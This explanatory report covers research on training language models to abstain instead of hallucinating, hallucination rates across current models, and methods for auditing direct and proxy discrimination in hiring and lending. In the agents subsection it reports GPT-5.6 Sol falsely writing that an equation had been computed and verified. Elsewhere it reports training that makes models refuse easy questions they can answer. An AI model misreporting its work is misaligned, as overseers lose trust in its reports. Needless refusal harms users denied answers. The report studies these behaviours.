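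The second stage depends on the mixture used in the first. When Gao and colleagues used right-or-wrong rewards for the whole first stage, the model stopped abstaining entirely, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. The model ended with 0% abstentions and 44.5% wrong answers.

KARL's advantage over the three-valued reward was larger on subjects outside its training data. On biomedical questions, the three-valued reward cut correct answers from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL raised them to 57.7% and reduced errors from 43.9% to 9.5%. On a set of reasoning problems, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 28% of the time and its accuracy fell by 11 points, while KARL's model abstained 11% of the time and its accuracy fell by 2 points.

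One weakness of the rule is that it counts a single lucky sample as knowledge. If a model gets a question right one time in eight, a group of eight samples will contain a right answer about two thirds of the time. When it does, KARL penalises abstention as heavily as an error, even though a user who asks the question once will usually get a false answer.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, instead use p, the share of the group's attempted answers that are right. They keep the three-valued reward and add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention. This discourages abstention when most attempts succeed and encourages it when most fail. In the group with six wrong answers, it raises the advantage of abstaining from 1.73 to 2.73, so it does nothing to prevent the trap. The benefits also look small. TIAR had a better abstention score than the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 test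 sets, and the results come from a single training run.

Search agents have an additional reason to abstain too early. To answer a question, they have to choose queries, read pages and combine what they find over several steps, while abstaining takes only one. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded such an agent with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed 0.05 for abstaining. Trained without SFT first, the agent abstained on 99.9% of the questions. Under GRPO, any reward above 0 for abstaining favours it over wrong answers when a group has no right answers.

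Adding unanswerable questions to the training data, as Shi and colleagues did for maths, gave inconsistent results. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the agent without SFT abstained on 52% of test questions, while an agent with SFT abstained on 2%.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, sets the abstention reward separately for each question. They first measure p, the share of attempts in which an agent trained without abstention answers the question correctly. The basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For a question with p = 0.3, the reward is 0.7 when γ is 1 but only 0.21 when γ is 0.2, so at the lower setting attempting an answer has a higher average reward than abstaining. During training, this reward also falls when the agent abstains more than expected and rises when it abstains less.

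| Agent with earlier SFT | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL made about as many errors as training with the fixed reward, but its share of correct answers was 4 percentage points higher. This is good evidence for setting the reward separately for each question. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. The developer still has to choose γ, and the choice becomes part of the trained model. The experiments covered only one 7-billion-parameter model, and only questions that require combining several facts.

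### When abstention spreads to easy questions

All of these methods depend on a model learning to abstain on hard questions while still answering easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show that training can make a model abstain on easy questions too. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, with a penalty for errors and a reward of 0 for abstaining. Within ten training steps, the median probability that the model would attempt an easy question fell from 1.000 to less than 0.01. It had not lost the facts, because when forced to answer the same questions, it was right 94–97% of the time.

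In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The model kept attempting the easy questions, so the habit of abstaining in the other runs had spread from the hard questions to the easy ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not cause this, because these runs used an algorithm without it.

Che and colleagues prove that the drift penalty (the KL term) fails here, although it should stop a model from changing this much. If a model attempts a question with probability p, the opposing effects of the reward and the penalty are both multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so both effects nearly vanish as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, so a developer who watches only the reward will think training is going well.

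Their theory predicts a collapse only if answering every question would lose points on average. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests that condition on a model that solved 70.1% of a set of school maths problems when it answered. With one point per correct answer and a penalty of λ per error, answering everything earns 0.701 − 0.299λ on average, so the threshold is λ = 2.34. At a quarter of the threshold, the trained models abstained on 1–3% of problems. At four times the threshold, they abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in eight out of eight attempts. A model that weighed each problem separately would have answered those, since at that penalty answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being correct is above about 90%. But at 1.25 times the threshold, the model still answered 94% of problems after 100 steps, so exceeding the threshold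 does not cause an immediate collapse.

GRPO creates a further problem once answers have become rare. If a group has one answer and seven abstentions, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Training then favors answering whenever the model's confidence is above 50%, so a penalty of 4.5, meant to require 82% confidence, has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

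A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but after about 6,000 more it recovered on most of the easy questions. Che and colleagues chose their training mixtures to meet the conditions for collapse, and forced the model to choose between answering and abstaining with its first token. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the problem because its data, which included retrieved documents, probably gave answering a higher average reward than abstaining. The practical lesson for developers is to check the model's accuracy on the training questions before choosing a penalty, and to track abstentions on easy questions during training.

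### Stating a confidence instead

Another way to avoid the collapse is to have the model always answer during training and also state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train with the reward

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of success.

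Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions come with paragraphs of text, after some of the paragraphs needed to answer them were removed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
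|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about 1 point and made the model's stated confidence nearly match its accuracy there. Stated confidence improved less on other subjects, where the error was 0.21. That is about half the original model's error, but stated confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 points on average.

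Good calibration is also not enough to decide which answers to withhold. A model that is right 62% of the time and reports 62% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. Training with the confidence reward produced 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on the other datasets. Withholding the least confident answers would remove errors at a better rate than chance, but also many right answers.

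Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward that counts correctness twice as heavily. They do so because p² hardly increases when p is close to zero, so the original reward gives a model little incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. With their reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold for answering rose from 47% to about 80%. However, they read the confidence from the model's activations instead of having the model state it, so these results do not show that stated confidence would work as well.

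With either version, the threshold for abstaining can be set after training. A medical service could show only answers with at least 90% confidence, and a quiz app could use the same model with a threshold of 30%. The risk is that the model may be overconfident on new subjects. If its confidence is 20 points too high, answers it rates at 90% will be right only about 70% of the time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which compares RL with a separate model that decides whether to show each answer, also distinguishes better selection of answers from reliable abstention across datasets. Damani and colleagues found that even after their training, a model asked the same question several times could give contradictory answers and state high confidence in each.

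## Factual errors that remain after training

Most of the training experiments described so far used small open models. The companies that sell the largest models disclose little about how they train them to reduce hallucination, so the evidence on those models comes from outside tests and the companies' own published results.

### How current models score

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' current results on AA-Omniscience v1.1, with 79% of answers right and a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. It therefore guesses wrong on about 12 of the 21 questions in every 100 that it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of 57% (51–63%, allowing for rounding).

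The table adds other models and shows the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The rates for Fable are derived from its scores in the same way. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from two announcements by the same firm, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

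| Model | Effort | Right | Net score | Wrong, as a share of non-correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | 79% | 67 | about 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Extra high | 78% | 65 | about 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | 77% | 64 | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | – | – | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | – | – | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | – | – | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | – | – | 4% |
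| Gemini 4 Argon | High | – | – | 4% |

More reasoning does not reliably reduce guessing. Fable becomes slightly more accurate with more reasoning, but its hallucination rate stays about the same. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher hallucination rate at high reasoning effort than at medium.

The two Gemini models make far fewer errors than Fable. They answer at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with Fable's 12%, because only 4% of their non-correct replies are wrong answers. But they also give fewer right answers. Fable holds the three highest net scores, so neither Gemini model can have a net score above 64, which limits its accuracy to about 66% at a 4% hallucination rate. If a Gemini model reaches that limit, it is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If its accuracy is only 55%, that ratio must exceed about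 2.4.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has a rate of 8%. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is even smaller.

Fable's scores also include some answers from another model, because Fable passes certain prompts to it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions.

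### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's published error rates are much lower. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day, OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, which raised the reported improvement from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance.

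Artificial Analysis (2026) measured rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol on AA-Omniscience. The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, because AA-Omniscience consists of difficult questions and its rate excludes those the model answered correctly. Astra hallucinates much less than Sol in both sources, but a reader who saw only the 2% figure would have a very different idea of how far to trust an answer to an obscure question.

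Reasoning settings can add to these gaps. In its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users and capability tests at the highest.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported errors much less often. The first result is more informative because OpenAI selected conversations in which an earlier model had made an error. A new model that was no more accurate overall, but made different mistakes, would also repeat fewer of the reported errors.

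### Rare facts and long answers

Even after post-training, models make errors about facts that appear rarely in the training text, but how often depends on how the question is asked. When Monperrus asked models about his own life, several invented nothing, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 52% hallucination rate for an October 2025 version of GPT-5 on the short questions of SimpleQA. One biography is a small sample, and a model describing someone's life can leave out what it does not know. A SimpleQA question is about one particular fact, so the model has to supply it or abstain.

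In long answers, even a low error rate per claim adds up. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports OpenAI's results on prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, a report with 100 claims would contain at least one error 55% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure. For example, a model that misidentifies a person will get several facts about them wrong. Still, someone who relies on a long report needs every important claim to be right, and the error rate per claim doesn't measure that well. The table also shows that progress isn't steady, because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5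 on both measures.

### Contradicting a supplied document

A model that summarises a document has the facts in front of it, so its errors can't be blamed on missing knowledge. Vectara, a company that sells search software, tests models by checking their summaries for statements the source documents don't support. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a software vendor's comparison, gives rates for three models that are no longer the newest: 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 had the worst result of the three on summaries, although it had one of the best net scores on AA-Omniscience at the time. A model can be relatively good at declining questions it can't answer and still add unsupported details to a text it has just read.

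The smaller GPT model also did better than the larger one, although OpenAI found that its larger models tend to make fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged. CodingFleet reports that reasoning modes make hallucination two to three times as common across all model families. This is possibly because a summary needs only the document, so extra knowledge and reasoning give the model more material to add.

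### False reports and unwarranted forecasts by agents

Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can also make false statements about their own work. OpenAI describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, when the script had only assigned the expected value. To estimate how common such behaviour is, OpenAI had the model continue real past ChatGPT conversations. The model misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. It apparently fabricated facts more often, though OpenAI considers such fabrications very rare overall and its automatic judge less precise in this category.

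Another problem is that an agent may have plenty of data that does not answer the question. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 large models whether a stock would close higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counts any probability as "commitment". A second experiment used 24 other market cases and replaced real figures with ones from a different date.

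| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different company | 3.5% |
| *Second experiment* | |
| A sparse panel with real figures | 24.5% |
| A full panel with real figures | 37.6% |
| A full panel with false technical indicators | 38.3% |
| A full panel with every figure false | 36.8% |

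The models rejected data that was obviously about something else, but false figures for the right asset had the same effect as real ones. The panel's professional look therefore seems to matter more than the information in it. The models could read the panels, since in a related experiment they answered 99.9% of questions correctly when the panel did contain the answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value.

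When a prompt told the models to classify an unknowable forecasting question before acting, they correctly called it inherently unpredictable 90% of the time at the full panel, and they almost never then gave a probability (4 of 910 cases). This instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%. So the models usually fail because they do not check whether a question has a knowable answer.

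Whether this counts as hallucination is debatable, because answering "52%" to a prompt for a "best directional probabilistic call" is not a false statement. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% counted as commitments, the full-panel figure would be 7.5% instead of 54.0%. The forecasts were still slightly worse than answering 50% every time, with an average squared error of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

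There were also large differences between models that the averages don't show. In the second experiment, three Claude models produced most of the effect, four models never committed and three nearly always did. Individual models' rates also varied widely between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 46% of the full panels with real figures in the second experiment, but on none of the questions in a later test covering cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5% and 86% respectively. These rates depend so much on the cases and the panel layout that they are a poor basis for ranking models.

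Fine-tuning removed the problem in a small model, but not reliably. Aggarwal trained Qwen2.5-3B on 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, and it then gave no forecasts on the 40 stock questions. But testing only the original prompt would have missed failures that appeared when the required reply format left no room for reasoning. Under that format, the trained models' accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, and in one run with slightly fewer training cases, the model gave definite answers to all 48 unknowable questions about cryptocurrency and weather.

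Models also have difficulty with tasks that require an agent to stop, not just to withhold a forecast. Aggarwal cites AgentAbstain, a benchmark of 263 paired tasks in which the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The best of 17 models reached 59.5% accuracy on the pairs.

### How much of the improvement comes from training

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 on AA-Omniscience when it appeared in November 2025, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. Scores have since risen a lot, but a model can score higher either by giving more correct answers or by declining to answer instead of guessing. Comparing successive versions of a model helps to separate the two. The table combines Artificial Analysis's published figures for Gemini with figures for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Artificial Analysis (2026),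 and shows the share of wrong answers calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of non-correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (on v1.1) | 79% | 12% | about 57% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro but made only slightly more than half as many errors. We would expect this pattern from training a model to abstain, and it resembles the results of research on three-valued rewards. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar way, with a hallucination rate 41 points lower and accuracy only 4 points higher.

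Fable 5.1 answered 1.8 points more questions correctly than its predecessor and 1.8 points more incorrectly, so its net score didn't change. Version 5.2 then halved the share of questions answered wrongly to 12%, mostly through greater knowledge. If it had guessed as often as 5.1 on the questions it couldn't answer, that share would have been about 15%, so roughly 9 points of the 12-point fall came from knowledge and 3 from guessing less. This split is only an estimate because the benchmark changed between the two versions, and the removal of easy questions probably makes the gain in knowledge look smaller than it was. Claude Opus 5 also improved through greater knowledge. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it gained 7 net points over Opus 4.8 even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

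None of these comparisons isolates the effect of post-training. A new version may also differ in size, pretraining data and reasoning settings, and laboratories seldom publish results for models that differ in only one of these. OpenAI's addendum comes closest to a controlled comparison, with results for two versions of GPT-5 released seven weeks apart. The later version, which OpenAI had updated to handle sensitive conversations better, answered 44% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 46% for the earlier one, and its hallucination rate was 52%, up from 49%. The changes are small, but they suggest that training for another purpose can slightly increase factual errors.

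## How direct and proxy discrimination are measured

Auditors can measure discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups of real applicants, or by comparing a system's decisions on two versions of the same application. Each method can miss bias that the other would find.

### Group measures

Suppose a hiring tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from Group A and 45 of 100 from Group B. The simplest measures use only these two rates:

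- selection-rate difference = 45% − 30% = 15 percentage points
- adverse impact ratio = 30% ÷ 45% = 0.67

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has a "four-fifths" guideline that flags a ratio of 0.8 or lower (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024). Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish such ratios for automated hiring tools, but the law doesn't require them to do anything more if a ratio is low. The EEOC wrote guidance on assessing adverse impact in AI hiring tools but later deleted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

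When a tool accepts almost everyone, the ratio of selection rates can be close to 1 even if the tool rejects one group much more often than another. If it selects 90% of Group A and 95% of Group B, the ratio is 0.95, but the tool rejects applicants from Group A twice as often as those from Group B.

Neither measure considers who was qualified. Three others do:

- false negative rate (FNR) = qualified applicants rejected ÷ all qualified applicants
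- false positive rate (FPR) = unqualified applicants selected ÷ all unqualified applicants
- precision = qualified applicants selected ÷ all applicants selected

A tool has equal error rates if both the FNR and the FPR are the same for each group. It is calibrated across groups if a given score means the same thing in each of them:

P(qualified | score, Group A) = P(qualified | score, Group B), for every score

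In the table, the tool gives only two scores, "select" and "reject". The last column shows the result if the employer lowers the standard for Group A until the selection rates match, assuming 5 of the 15 additional people selected are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B | Group A, lower bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 38 | 47 | 38 |
| Selected | 30 | 45 | 45 |
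| Selected and qualified | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Qualified, as a share of those rejected | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 17% | 26% |

The original tool is perfectly calibrated, but it fails the four-fifths test and rejects qualified people from Group A much more often than qualified people from Group B. Lowering the bar raises the adverse impact ratio to 1 and nearly equalises the false negative rates, but the tool is no longer calibrated and Group A has a higher false positive rate than Group B. Whether this counts as successful debiasing depends on which measure in the table is used.

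### Why the measures conflict

A better tool could reduce these conflicts but not remove them, unless it made no errors. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. The tool correctly selects p × (1 − FNR) of the group and wrongly selects (1 − p) × FPR. Precision determines the ratio of wrong to correct selections, which is (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Solving for the false positive rate gives

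FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ. It is 0.61 for Group A and 0.89 for Group B, so Group B's false positive rate must be about 1.45 times Group A's. The exceptions are a tool with 100% precision, which has no false positives, and one that selects no qualified people.

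*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 Broward County defendants in the data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, even if precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

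The identity concerns precision at one cut-off. A score with many levels can be calibrated and still have unequal precision above a cut-off, because one group may have more people just above it. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such scores have a similar conflict between calibration and equal average scores across groups for people with the same outcome.

Mathematics can't determine which measure should take priority. In a bail decision, a false positive may jail someone who would not have reoffended. In hiring, a false positive gives an unqualified person a chance, while false negatives harm applicants.

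A more practical problem in hiring is that employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. An auditor who uses recruiters' past judgements instead would find no errors in a tool that copied the recruiters' bias. Comparing selection rates avoids the problem because it requires no labels, but it can't show whether a gap reflects bias or a real difference between the groups of applicants.

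### Gaps too small for a ratio

Estimating group ratios precisely also takes a lot of data. With 100 applicants per group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.67 runs from about 0.46 to 0.96, so even a 15-point gap doesn't establish that the true ratio is below 0.8.

Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate applicants from 1 to 5 using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, then calculated adverse impact ratios for three possible cut-offs. When only a 5 counted as selected, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants were selected at higher rates, and with a cut-off of 3 there was almost no difference. The estimates at cut-offs of 4 and 5 were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

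The pool had about 360 Black and 312 White applicants. If a fifth of each group got the top score, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 6 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily go undetected.

The choice of cut-off also affects whether other models pass the four-fifths test. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues' *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"* covers 11 models, nearly all of which could fail the test at some cut-off. The ratios varied widely between models, largely because some models give higher scores than others. An employer that publishes a ratio for only one cut-off therefore reveals little about how the model behaves at another.

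### Paired audits

A paired audit changes only a group signal in otherwise identical cases. Researchers first used the method on people. In 2004, for example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment that tested employers' responses to résumés with names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal. Gaebler and colleagues adapted the design to language models:

1. They removed each applicant's name, pronouns, title and college, along with details such as a mention of a husband or of racial background.
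2. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, with names that strongly signal the group.
3. They gave each version one of three large, diverse Texas universities, chosen at random regardless of the group.
4. They had the models rate every version.

The effect of a signal is then

average of (rating with signal A − rating with signal B)

The subtraction cancels out differences in qualifications, which makes small effects detectable. When a model rated the same application repeatedly, its ratings varied by about half a point. If that is the standard deviation, the average difference over 801 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

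The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a result of no difference could simply mean that the model had not detected the signal.

Because only the changed details differ systematically, they must cause any gap in the ratings. The gap measures direct discrimination when the auditor changes a race field, and reliance on names as a proxy when the auditor changes a name. The result holds only for the task tested. Gaebler and colleagues found slightly higher ratings for women and minority applicants, while Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) found in *What's in a Name?* that models gave less favourable advice about people with names common among women and minorities.

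A paired audit can't detect bias that acts through details it doesn't vary. Gaebler and colleagues replaced every college with one of three neutral ones, so their audit could not have detected a penalty for attending Morehouse. The Texas applications also contained other clues to race and gender, since a simple classifier could predict both about as well after the names, pronouns and colleges were removed as before.

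### Matched-guise probing

Dialect is one such clue, and matched-guise probing tests its effect by presenting the same content in two dialects and comparing the judgements. Linguists developed the method by playing recordings of one speaker using two languages or dialects and asking listeners what they thought of the person in each recording. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues applied the idea to language models, using African American English and Standard American English.

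For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". The auditor can compare the model's decisions, or the probability it gives to a judgement x about the speaker, such as "lazy":

association = average of log [P(x | dialect version) ÷ P(x | standard version)]

If the probability is 6% for the dialect version and 3% for the standard one, the natural logarithm of their ratio is 0.69. A value of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

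The method can reveal covert bias, which appears when a text signals a group without naming it. A model may show no overt bias, which appears when the text names the group, and still treat speakers of a dialect worse.

But changing a text's dialect changes more than the writer's apparent group. A model might mark down any text that looks informal, whoever wrote it. Adding a third version, informal but in standard dialect, would help distinguish bias against the group from a penalty for informality. Someone who speaks the dialect should also check that the translation preserves the meaning.

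### Whether one cue can represent a group

Most audits of language models use a single cue, usually a name, to draw conclusions about a whole group. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues for the same group give the same result. They asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race with a first name, dialect, earlier conversations by a user of that race, or an explicit statement. For each prompt, they measured how far the cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated the shifts across prompts.

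| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Same race, earlier conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

The type of cue affected the pattern of answers more than the race it signalled did, and could also reverse the conclusion about bias. On identical legal questions, GPT-5.2 appeared to give Black users more favourable answers with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

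The correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users doesn't prove equal treatment, however. A constant gap doesn't lower a correlation, so if a model recommended $5,000 less to every Black user, the correlation could still be 1. Tonneau and colleagues also compared average outcomes. They found little difference between the races when names or earlier conversations signaled race, but frequent differences when the signal was dialect or stated race. The format of the cues may explain some of the other correlations. Names and stated race both appeared in a short note before the question, while the dialect versions changed the wording of the question.

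The cues also differed in how clearly they signalled race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to infer the user's race, it correctly identified Black users 99.4% of the time when the prompt stated their race, 14.8% from dialect and 5–12% from first names. Agreement in the Texas audit was much higher, at 90%, but that audit used full names chosen for their strong association with a group. An audit with weak cues may find no bias only because the model doesn't infer race from them.

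Some of the differences come from features unrelated to race. The earlier conversations raised the prompts' reading level by about five school grades, while dialect lowered it by 0.65 of a grade. Reading level independently affected the answers. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and controlling for features such as reading level. Their results give good reason to distrust broad claims based on a single cue, but a name audit can still show how a model treats names.

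### How strong a proxy is

An auditor choosing what else to vary needs to know which inputs reveal group membership. Ceccon and colleagues measure how much all the fields together reveal by using the AUC of their model that predicts the protected attribute. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

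An auditor can calculate the same figure for a single field, but an average over everyone can hide a value that reveals a few people's race almost with certainty. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 1,300 are Black. Twenty applicants list Morehouse, and 19 of them are Black. A field that records only whether someone attended Morehouse has an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing, because most Black applicants did not attend.

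Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore looks for the value or range of values with the highest share of group members. The strength of the evidence is the Bayes factor:

B = odds of membership given the value ÷ odds of membership overall

For Morehouse, B is (19 ÷ 1) ÷ (1,300 ÷ 8,700), or about 127. A fixed percentage would set a stricter test for smaller groups than a fixed B does. If a value counted as a proxy only when at least 95% of the people with it belonged to the group, it would need a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but 614 for one that makes up 3%. With B fixed at 19, the cut-off for the smaller group is 37%.

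Chance can distort the search for the most revealing value, because a value that only one person has always shows a share of 0% or 100%. Sharma recommends confidence intervals and a correction for testing many values. Lenders often have to estimate race from names and addresses. Estimating race this way makes proxies look weaker, so it requires a lower cut-off.

Some fields reveal a person's group only in combination. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) reports that no woman in its German credit data was both single and borrowing to buy a car, so any single applicant with a car loan in these data is a man. The paper also proves that two models can make the same decision about every realistic applicant even if only one uses the protected attribute. For example, suppose one model favours single men with car loans and the other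 favours all single applicants with car loans. A test that changes only the sex field would flag the first model and pass the second, although both make the same decision about everyone in these data.

### When a proxy carries real information

A model does not necessarily use a strong proxy in its data, and when it does, the use may be legitimate. Length of credit history is a proxy for age, but it also helps predict whether someone will repay a loan. If a longer history changes a lender's decision, that alone doesn't show age discrimination.

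Sharma cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which a field is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link with a protected group. One way to apply this definition is to check whether the field still predicts the outcome among people of the same group. For Earnest, a student lender that used the average default rate of an applicant's college, this would mean checking whether that rate predicted repayment among borrowers of the same race with similar incomes and debts. If it did not, the rate gave the lender little information except about race.

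Sharma objects that under this definition a field's status depends on what the lender wants to predict, and instead measures how much the field reveals about the group. That approach needs a cut-off for B. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, suggests basing it on fields that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This makes the test consistent with current practice but doesn't show that current practice is fair.

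The same difficulty affects paired audits. A name is almost no evidence of whether someone can do a job, so a decision that changes when only the name changes is hard to defend. But a dialect might matter slightly for a job that involves formal writing, and a college might be some evidence of training. In such cases, an auditor has to compare how much the decision changes with how much change the evidence justifies, as some audits of language models now try to do. Even a justified statistical inference may be unacceptable or illegal if it penalises individuals for the average record of their group.

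### What the measures could show about Workday

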